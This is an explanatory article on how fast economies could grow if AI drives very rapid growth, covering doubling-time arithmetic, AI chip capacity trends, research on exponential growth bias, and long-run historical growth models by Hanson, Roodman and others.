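# Very fast economic growth: what happens when an economy doubles in months instead of decades

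## Doubling times and how fast they add up

In very fast economic growth, a whole economy's output doubles within a few years, or even months. The world economy has never done this. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that pace it would take about 23 years to double. Some standard growth models allow much faster growth once machines can do most of the work that people do now, and a number of people who build artificial intelligence expect it soon. Many economists doubt it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas list forecasts from AI insiders that range from 10 percent a year to a doubling every year. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. At that rate an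 economy doubles in about 14 to 18 years, compared with about 7 years at 10 percent.

### Output, GDP and capital

Output is everything an economy produces in a given period, such as bread, haircuts, ships and software. Statisticians add these up at market prices, and a country's total is its gross domestic product, or GDP. Only final goods and services count. The flour a bakery buys is not counted separately because the price of the bread already includes it, but the bakery's new oven is counted as investment. World output is the sum of all countries' GDP.

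Output measured in money also rises when prices rise, even if nobody produces more. Real output is the quantity of goods and services produced, and its official measure is real GDP, which statisticians adjust for price changes. (The price indexes they use work less well when growth is very fast.) Growth in money terms can be much faster than real growth even in ordinary times. In the third quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in current dollars and 4.3 percent in real terms, with higher prices accounting for the difference, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

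The 4.3 percent figure is an annual rate. US output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months, and the Bureau, which compiles the US accounts, reports how much it would grow in a full year at that pace. A doubling time is meaningful only if the growth rate lasts, and these quarterly rates vary widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts them from 0.1 percent in early 2025, which would double output in about 700 years, to the latest 4.3 percent, which would double it in 16. The Bureau's first estimate for that latest quarter was 3.4 percent, which would double output in 21 years.

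GDP per head, which is GDP divided by population, is a better guide than total GDP to how well off people are. World population grows by a little under 1 percent a year, so GDP per head grows more slowly than total GDP and takes roughly thirty years to double. If GDP doubled in months, the two would grow at nearly the same rate, because population barely changes in that time.

Capital means produced things that help to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, robots and computers, but not money or shares. Output is a flow, measured per year, while capital is a stock, measured on a given date. Each year people put part of output into new capital, and some of the old capital wears out. If the stock has grown by the end of the year, it can help to produce more output the next year. This loop is one reason growth compounds, and better technology is another.

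### The doubling formula

Suppose a quantity takes a time T to double. After a time t it has gone through t/T doublings, so its size at the end, divided by its size at the start, is

growth multiple = 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings multiply an economy's size by 1,024, or about a thousand. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, and thirty by about a billion.

The annual growth rate, g, is the fraction by which a quantity grows in one year. If the doubling time, T, is measured in years, then g = 2^(1/T) − 1 and T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth models mostly use a continuous growth rate, r, which treats growth as compounding at every instant rather than once a year. The quantity at time t is then its starting value times exp(rt), and the doubling time is about 0.693 divided by r. Continuous rates also add exactly, so the growth rate of GDP is the growth rate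 of population plus the growth rate of GDP per head.

At today's pace of growth, annual and continuous growth rates hardly differ. World growth of 3.1 percent a year is a continuous rate of 3.05 percent. But for an economy that doubles every six months, the annual rate is 300 percent and the continuous rate is 139 percent, so it matters which rate a forecaster means.

The usual shortcut for finding a doubling time in years, the rule of 70, is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. For 2 percent growth it correctly gives 35 years, but it becomes less accurate as annual rates rise. At 30 percent a year it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6, and at 300 percent it gives less than three months instead of six. The rule stays accurate at any speed if the growth rate is continuously compounded.

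| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate | Annual growth rate | Multiple after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 7.2% | 1.07 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 years | 35% | 41% | 1.41 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 12 months | 69% | 100% | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6 months | 139% | 300% | 4 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 3 months | 277% | 1,500% | 16 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
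| 1 month | 832% | 409,500% | 4,096 | about 10^18 | about 10^36 |

From the first row to the 6-month row, the annual growth rate rises 150-fold, while the ten-year multiple rises from 1.22 to a million. The last row is only arithmetic, because no physical economy could grow 10^36-fold. A one-month doubling time can therefore describe only a short burst or something that starts out tiny.

### Where known rates fall

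The United States and other rich countries, which grow around 2 percent a year, are near the top row. China had the fastest sustained growth of any large economy. By official figures, its output grew about 10 percent a year on average between 1980 and 2010, doubling about every seven years and increasing 17-fold over the three decades. Small countries have briefly grown faster, as Guyana did when it began producing offshore oil.

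Forecasters usually use "explosive growth" to mean that world output grows by 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 percent, the economy would double every 2.6 years and be 14 times as large after ten years, compared with 1.4 times as large at the present rate.

The forecasts that Moll and Imas collect fall on both sides of that line. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, a doubling every five to seven years. That would put rich economies at or above China's best pace. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* gives a figure of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to take into account "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year.

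They advise first deciding how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate that requires. Doubling income in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold increase takes 16.6 percent, and another fifteen years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. They add that growth would not jump to its new rate overnight, so it would have to be faster in the later years. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, for instance, doubling income on schedule would take about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten. They have also bet money that US real GDP per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

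### Steady growth and accelerating growth

The calculations so far assume exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling is faster than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 10, the third 5, and so on. Any number of these doublings fits within 40 years, and at year 40 the formula gives infinity. A real economy can't become infinite, so the equation must stop describing it by then.

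One equation covers both kinds. Let output Y increase at the speed

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

where a is a positive constant. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is positive, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, so b = 1 gives the halving series above. If b is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last and the growth rate sinks toward zero. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe the same three-way split in a simple model of self-improving machines by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. There the question is whether each gain in a machine's capability makes the next gain harder or easier to get. With decreasing returns growth fades, and with increasing returns capability goes to infinity in finite time.

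A positive b need not produce dramatic growth soon. The time to infinity is 1 divided by the product of b and the starting growth rate. An economy that starts at 3 percent growth reaches infinity in 33 years if b is 1, but in 333 years if b is 0.1. When b is 0.1, the first doubling takes 22.3 years, compared with 23.1 under exponential growth, a difference that would be hard to detect in ordinary economic data. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about their larger model, in which, close to the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge.

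"Explosive" can also describe growth with increasing returns, whatever the current growth rate. In this sense, an economy growing at 3 percent could be explosive, while one that grew at a steady 40 percent forever would not be. In forecasts, "explosive growth" usually refers to the percentage.

### A fast sector inside a slow economy

A sector can double in months while the economy as a whole barely grows. Its contribution to total growth is its share of output multiplied by its own growth rate, so a small sector adds little. Suppose a sector makes up 0.1 percent of output and doubles every six months, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Total output starts at 100 and prices do not change.

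| Year | Fast sector | Rest of economy | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 0.4 | 99.9 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 99.9 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 99.9 | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 99.9 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 102.4 | 99.9 | 51% | 61% |
| 6 | 409.6 | 99.9 | 80% | 152% |

For two years, the sector's growth would be hard to find in the national accounts. In the third year, total growth would be typical of a good year in a rich country. Two years later, the sector would make up half of the economy, and total growth would be above 30 percent and still rising.

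The growth rate in the last column rises every year, even though each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. One part doubles every six months and the other never grows. The total grows faster only because the fast part makes up a larger share of it each year. Its growth rate would level off just below the fast part's rate of 300 percent a year. Rising growth rates are therefore not by themselves evidence of hyperbolic growth.

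The example also leaves out most of what slows real sectors down. Its sector never runs short of materials, power, workers or customers, which a real industry has to find in the rest of the economy.

The closest real case is the stock of AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI systems. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the total computing capacity of these chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. Growth has since slowed. In November 2026 Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, put the latest year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, a doubling time of about 8.7 months.

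Sales of new chips, which are a flow, have a doubling time close to that of the stock. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The two doubling times should be similar, because under steady exponential growth a stock and the flow that feeds it grow at the same rate. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

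The doubling time depends on what is measured. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of one family of AI chips by about 65 percent in units, while the computing power it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Li's index of the capacity to run AI agents, which do long tasks on their own, rose 4.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of five and a half months, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Revenue grows more slowly, partly because a dollar buys more computing power with each generation of chips. Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing capacity, took in $96.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, 106 percent more than a year earlier, which is a doubling in just under a year, according to Ynetnews' *Nvidia revenue doubles as AI giant lays out next phase*.

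Some smaller quantities have doubled even faster. Anthropic's spending on computing has roughly quadrupled each year, the same pace as the imaginary sector in the table, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has lately doubled about once a month. Neither rate shows how fast a whole economy can grow, because the spending and the usage both started from almost nothing and could draw on a vastly larger outside supply of chips, power and money.

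Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is still less than 1 percent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion, so the stock of chips can double in under nine months while world output grows by 3.1 percent in a year. But if the spending doubled every year, in six years it would reach $64 trillion, about half of what the world now produces. Epoch AI already thinks that producing computing power faster than at the present pace would require "dramatic economic changes".

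## Why people misjudge repeated doubling

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, but most people who estimate such growth by intuition guess far too low. They project it too close to a straight line, as if the quantity grew by a similar amount in each period. Psychologists and economists call this tendency exponential growth bias. It can make people too quick to dismiss a forecast of very fast growth, though there are also sound reasons to doubt such forecasts. The same error can lead an enthusiast to name a growth rate that is far too high.

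### How large the error is

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) shows how hard it is to believe the right prediction for a series that grows exponentially. In its example, an index stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

Two years earlier, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria had asked people to extend rising series of this kind, such as an index of pollution, by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that when the true series grows as exp(bx), where x is the number of years, people's answers grew roughly as exp(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. People applied a steady growth factor that was much too small. With a β of 0.2, someone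 continuing the index from 148 would reach only about 400 by 1980, less than the 613 they would get by repeating the last yearly increase of 93 five times. Showing people more of the series did not help, as the 1978 paper's title indicates.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in people's finances using US household surveys from 1977 and 1983. Interviewers asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. About 98 percent gave too low a rate. Households with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, saved less and had lower net worth.

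That question tests more than compounding, though. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might well answer 20 percent, but the true rate is about 35 percent a year because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Levy and Tasoff (2016) object in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* that it was a single question, that nobody earned anything for getting it right, and that answers also depend on what people think a normal interest rate is.

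In a cleaner test of their own, they recruited 569 adults from a representative US panel and paid them up to 80 cents for accuracy on each of ten questions. In one, participants had to say how much an asset that doesn't grow would need to be worth to match a $100 asset after it grows by 10 percent a period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while someone who adds $10 each period would say $300. Participants had a week and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Even so, about a third gave answers that best fitted pure straight-line growth, and only 4 percent counted as fully accurate. Education and age made no difference.

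Levy and Tasoff give each person an accuracy score, α, which is 0 for straight-line thinking and 1 for correct compounding. After T periods of growth at a rate i, the person perceives a growth multiple of

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) × i × T

The typical participant scored a little over one half. Someone with a score of exactly one half would answer $365 instead of $673, much closer to the straight line than to the truth. For something that doubles every six months for five years, the same person would estimate a 63-fold increase instead of 1,024-fold. (Levy and Tasoff fitted the formula to questions about savings, so this is only an illustration.) At the growth rates of rich countries, the bias causes only a small error. After 35 years of 2 percent growth, the same person would think the economy had grown 1.77-fold, when it had doubled.

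Participants with accurate perceptions also had 55 to 90 percent more savings than fully biased ones with similar incomes, ages and education. That estimate comes from the 296 people whose finances were on record, and Levy and Tasoff caution that it does not establish that accurate perceptions caused the higher savings.

People can underestimate exponential growth even when they are looking back at recent, widely followed events. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a study from March 2020 in which Americans estimated the number of US COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent.

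### What reduces the bias

Stating a doubling time works better than stating a growth rate. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested this on 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or mathematics. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and answered without a calculator. Some learned that cases grew by 26 percent a day, others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same speed. A second question used slower growth: 9 percent a day, or doubling every eight days. Schonger and Sele also varied the task, asking half of the students to estimate the number of cases after 30 days and the other half to estimate how long it would take to reach a million.

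| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rate | Median answer, given doubling time | Share underestimating growth (rate / doubling time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% / 67% |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% / 41% |
| Days until 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42% / 21% |
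| Days until 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 | 54% / 28% |

When students were given the growth rate, their median answer was 15,000 cases, not far above the roughly 8,600 that comes from adding the same number of cases every day. When they were given the doubling time, the median was 17 times higher, though still only a quarter of the true figure. Asking "how long until" helped even more when growth was fast, and the median answer was then exactly right whether students were given the growth rate or the doubling time.

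A forecaster could apply this to economic growth by saying that output doubles every six months and asking when it will be ten times as large (after about 20 months). It would be less helpful to say that output grows by 300 percent a year and ask how large it will be in five years. We can only guess whether the improvement carries over from a month of infections to years of economic growth, but changing the wording is easy.

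Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In a further analysis of the same experiment, *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele report that 83 percent of the students given growth rates, and 91 percent of those given doubling times, expected most other participants to guess too low. Most of them had guessed too low themselves.

Working through the growth in steps reduces the bias more. In another of their studies, Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of US coronavirus cases and that it was doubling every three days. One group went straight to an estimate for 15 days later. The other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final estimates were 173 percent higher than the first group's. A three-sentence warning that people tend to forget the acceleration also partly reduced the bias. Lammers and colleagues suspect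 that both methods worked unusually well because people were thinking about the virus so much.

The evidence on whether teaching reduces the bias is mixed. Schonger and Sele cite some experiments in which it partly did and others in which it had almost no effect. Levy and Tasoff gave some participants an interactive graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate. The graph made the simplest questions almost trivial, but it had no measurable effect on accuracy. Their explanation is that the people who would have used the graph were already using other tools. They also cite a study in rural China in which a face-to-face explanation of compounding, together with financial advice, had a large effect on saving.

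Ordinary charts aren't a reliable remedy either, since people underestimate exponential growth on graphs as well as in lists of numbers. They are good at extending straight lines, as Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, confirmed with 521 participants. That suggests using a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady growth appears as a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that such an axis would help people anticipate the size of exponential growth. But readers have to convert the line back into quantities. On a logarithmic chart, 2 percent growth and 300 percent growth are both straight lines, and readers can tell them apart only by the slope and the labels.

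People also judge growth more accurately when the numbers are inverted, so that they fall instead of rise. When Timmers and Wagenaar presented falling series, the error was considerably smaller, and about a quarter of the people who saw numbers answered correctly. Growth in output per worker could be presented the same way, as a fall in the hours of work needed to make a given product.

### Doubts that better arithmetic would not remove

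People who get the arithmetic right may still find very fast growth hard to take seriously because they have never lived through it. Lammers and colleagues cite research on Israel's hyperinflation of the early 1980s suggesting that living through exponential growth makes people more receptive to information that corrects their misjudgments of it. Israelis saw prices multiply, however, and nobody has seen the output of a large economy double every year.

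Steady doubling also gives little warning while the quantity is small. *Microbial Primer* (2026), an introduction to the growth of epidemics, gives the example of an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water. If the number of drops doubles every ten seconds, the pool overflows after six minutes, yet at five minutes it is only about 1.5 percent full. For most of that time, a person standing beside the pool would notice nothing unusual. Having seen nothing unusual is therefore weak evidence for or against a flood, and most small things that grow quickly stop long before they fill the pool.

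The long record of steady growth is much better evidence. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows that US income per person has stayed close to a line rising 2 percent a year since 1870. Income fell well below the line in the Great Depression and later returned to it. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all spread during that period, and none of them permanently raised the trend. It is therefore reasonable to want strong evidence before believing that the next technology will multiply the growth rate by five or fifty.

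The inference assumes that growth will keep coming from the same kinds of causes. If machines became able to replace most human labor, a 150-year record from before they could would be a poorer guide. Growth also looks less steady over a longer period. Tamay Besiroglu, in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, argues that accelerations on this scale have happened before, with the spread of farming and again with industry. So the disagreement is partly about which period of the past is the right comparison, which practice with compounding won't settle.

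If someone doubts that an economy could grow this fast, a fairly easy way to check whether they have misjudged the doubling is to ask how much larger it would be after ten years. An economy that doubles every year would be about a thousand times larger, so a person who says "about ten times" has made a mistake. A person who says "a thousand times, and that is why I don't believe it" understands the doubling but doubts that an economy could grow that much.

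### Forecasts that are too high

Amara's law, a well-known saying among technologists, is that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the overestimate to excited people losing sight of the mundane reasons why a new technology has little immediate effect, and the underestimate to people in general overlooking how its consequences compound. The saying is a rule of thumb drawn from experience, and it is consistent with the same person making both errors.

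Moll and Imas are concerned with the excited people. Because growth rates sound smaller than they are, they advise starting from how much richer people will become. They expect that most people would name much lower rates if asked that way. They offer no experiment to support this, but it fits what psychologists have found.

Exponential growth bias can push forecasts up. Suppose someone expects people to be three and a half times as rich in 15 years, and calculates the annual growth rate by dividing the 250 percent increase by 15. This gives 16.7 percent a year, but the correct rate is 8.7 percent. The forecaster has nearly doubled the growth rate without being any more optimistic, and anyone who compounds the stated rate will take it as a prediction of a tenfold increase.

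Some cautious growth forecasts look bolder once we work out the income levels they imply. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists how much growth various authors expect AI to add each year. Economists at Goldman Sachs put it at 1.5 percentage points in March 2023, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek put it at 2.8 points two months later. Added to 2 percent growth, the second figure would double incomes in 15 years.

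Moll and Imas suggest several reasons why people close to AI might expect too much growth. The main one is that they extrapolate from their surroundings to the whole economy. People at a company whose spending on computing quadruples every year are as used to fast growth as everyone else is to slow growth. But most of the economy is things like housing, health care and transport, and AI researchers learn little at work about how fast those can change. Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning, or believing what one would like to be true, and the appeal of growth theory's elegant mathematics, in which a few seemingly harmless assumptions are enough to produce explosive growth.

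These are conjectures about other people's psychology, and even if true, they would not show that a forecast was wrong. People inside AI companies also see new capabilities before anyone else. Moll and Imas accept much of what those people report and describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI. They disagree with them about how quickly capabilities turn into output, for economic reasons that don't depend on anyone being biased. They also point out that Anthropic's own economic model produces double-digit growth only in the scenario the company labels "extreme", although its chief executive has spoken of such rates.

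## What long-run economic history says about faster growth

World output grows much faster now than it did in the Middle Ages, and researchers describe the long-run record in two ways. Some divide history into long eras, each with a steady doubling time, and find that growth jumps when a new era begins. Others find that growth has been speeding up all along because larger economies grow faster. If either pattern continued, output would eventually double within weeks. But the early data are poor, and there are very few past accelerations to learn from.

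### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson calls these eras growth modes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long. He gave each mode its own exponential curve, then chose the sizes and growth rates that brought the combined curve closest to the data on a logarithmic scale.

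The simplest way to combine the curves is to add them. A new mode then starts out too small to notice and later takes over, like the fast sector inside a slow economy described earlier. But a plain sum makes each takeover quite abrupt, and the industrial revolution was gradual. To fit it, Hanson had to add a mode with a 58-year doubling time and no obvious historical meaning. He prefers a formula that lets the speed of each takeover vary:

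output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes. If a is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. The table gives the results from the May 2000 version.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part | Growth in output it brought |
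|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 590-fold |

Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The table lists a shorter doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, because in his model the economy was still partway through the change from farming to industry.

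He assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. Farming's doubling time was about 250 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's was about 145 times shorter than farming's. For a third ratio, he used the evolution of animal brains. The maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times as long as the hunting economy took to double. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

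Other versions give different doubling times. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 mailing-list message, announced a first draft with a range of one month to four years. The plain sum in the May 2000 version gives a range of 18 days to four years. The abstract of Hanson's later revision has a doubling time in "days, not years", but says history only "weakly suggests" it.

His dates for the change vary even more. If each mode lasts until it has multiplied output by as much as an earlier one did, the next change comes in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 under the plain sum, depending on which earlier mode he uses. Under his preferred model, it comes in 1976, 1996 or 2072.

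That model also implies that growth should have kept rising. With the values in the table, output should by now be doubling about every 12 years, but at today's growth rate of 3.1 percent a year it takes about 23. Part of the gap arises because De Long's data add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth to allow for better and more varied goods. Adding that to today's rate still gives a doubling time of more than 18 years. The plain sum did better when Hanson fitted both models only to data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while the preferred model predicted 22-fold. The actual figure in his data was 37-fold.

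### Hyperbolic growth

The other reading goes back to *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, which the journal Science published in November 1960. If people had no effect on one another, two populations that each grew by 1 percent a year would also grow by 1 percent when combined, so size would make no difference. But people compete for resources and copy each other's inventions, so a population's growth rate can depend on its size. The equation is the one given earlier for accelerating growth, here in the notation of the economist David Roodman:

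dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

The growth rate is s × Y^B, where Y is output (or population, in the 1960 paper) and s is a positive constant. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If B is 0.55, it grows about 1.5 times as fast.

The time to infinity given earlier comes from dividing both sides by Y^(1+B) and integrating. If output starts at Y₀, then after a time t

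Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − s × B × t

When B is positive, the right-hand side falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at t = 1/(B × s × Y₀^B). Y^(−B) can be zero only if Y is infinite.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their curve to 24 estimates of past population and found a B close to 1. Under their formula, population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Under the same formula, population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

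The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster didn't expect the prediction to come true, because he thought social, biological or ecological limits would hold population down, according to Rocha (2026) in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*.

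Shendruk shows that the formula stayed close to actual population until the 1990s, but population growth had begun to slow well before then. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), it peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. When the date arrived, population was growing by a little under 1 percent a year, which would double it in more than 70 years.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted a similar equation to population estimates covering a million years. Using data up to 1960, just before growth began to slow, he estimated B at 1.22.

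### Roodman's model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the equation to world output since 10,000 BC and added small random shocks that continually raise or lower output. Because growth depends on the size of output, each shock also changes all later growth. A plague or a lucky invention can therefore delay the takeoff or bring it forward by thousands of years. Of 20 simulated histories that start from the output of 10,000 BC, one takes off by 3000 BC, and others still have not by AD 5000.

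Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, and actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Starting from output in 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, but only if the equation is right. The version he posted as a preprint in May 2026 has the same median date.

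The model fits the last 200 years less well. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated paths. By the same test, output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and has been unusually low since 1990.

The equation predicts the economy's growth rate from its size alone, so the recent slow growth affects the date. Without the random disturbances, a curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has output growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. If we start from today's 3.1 percent instead, the same B gives a date around 2086. With data only up to 2000, Roodman gets a median date of 2031, so another 19 years of data made the date 16 years later. Growth since 2019 has also been well below the curve, so newer data would probably make it later again.

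Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out has become important, such as the time new ideas take to spread or the energy that production needs. In one simulation he let production use up natural resources, and output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look, and that it could explode or collapse. If it does explode, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

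### People, ideas and output

Both readings need some reason why a larger economy would grow faster. The usual explanation is a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a field, which only one farmer can plant.

Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation can add four units of each input instead of one, which brings each to 6 and output to 36. If technology had stayed the same, output would have risen only as fast as the other inputs.

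In Hanson's account, the size of the economy matters for a different reason. A new growth mode may be impossible in an economy below a certain size, or a larger economy may get more chances to discover one.

Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and when output rose, population rose with it. But from about 1880 birth rates in the industrial countries went into a lasting decline, even though people were getting richer, and the rest of the world later followed. The worldwide average fell from 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. More output now mostly means higher incomes instead of more people. Unless something else takes the place of the additional people, as AI might, the old feedback loop between population and output can't keep speeding up growth.

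A richer society can also spend more on research without having more people, and Roodman's equations allow for this. He points out that growth models produce steady growth only if some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate that the rest of the economy doesn't affect. He thinks we can't rule out that two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries are a pause in a longer acceleration. That's true, but two centuries is a long time for growth per person to hold steady while the economy became many times larger.

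### How much the old data can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution and found very little. He says Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book, and the best-founded archaeological data fit hyperbolic growth slightly poorly. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thinks this could just as well have been a one-time change.

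Whether population growth appears to have accelerated after AD 1 can depend on which estimate is used for the world's population in that year. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population history many researchers use, put it at 170 million. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate is 231 million, as *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500, the lower figure implies that population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years after it, a clear acceleration. With the higher figure, it doubled about every 1,700 years in both periods, so growth did not accelerate. One set of estimates that Roodman uses to weight his data gives a margin of error of 75 percent for AD 1.

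Ancient output is even less certain than ancient population, because researchers have to guess what people earned. De Long estimated it from population, assuming that incomes were higher when population grew faster. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that in his data growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. But much of that pattern was already in the population figures, so the output data are not separate evidence for it. Roodman instead assumed that income was $400 a year in 10,000 BC and, for most dates before 1500, rose and fell with population. This implies that incomes fell after the Black Death, when historians think they rose in Europe.

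Roodman checked whether errors in the old data would change his result. Lowering all the output figures, with larger cuts to older figures, moves the median date from 2047 to 2050, and raising them moves it to 2043. So the date is not very sensitive to errors that all run in the same direction. The test is less useful for telling steady acceleration from a few jumps, since that distinction can depend on an error in one figure.

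Roodman agreed with Garfinkel that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, but objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, even though any B above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the objection. Garfinkel's estimate of B from population data up to 1700 ranges from about −0.2 to 0.5, so it is compatible with steady exponential growth and very nearly with Roodman's 0.55.

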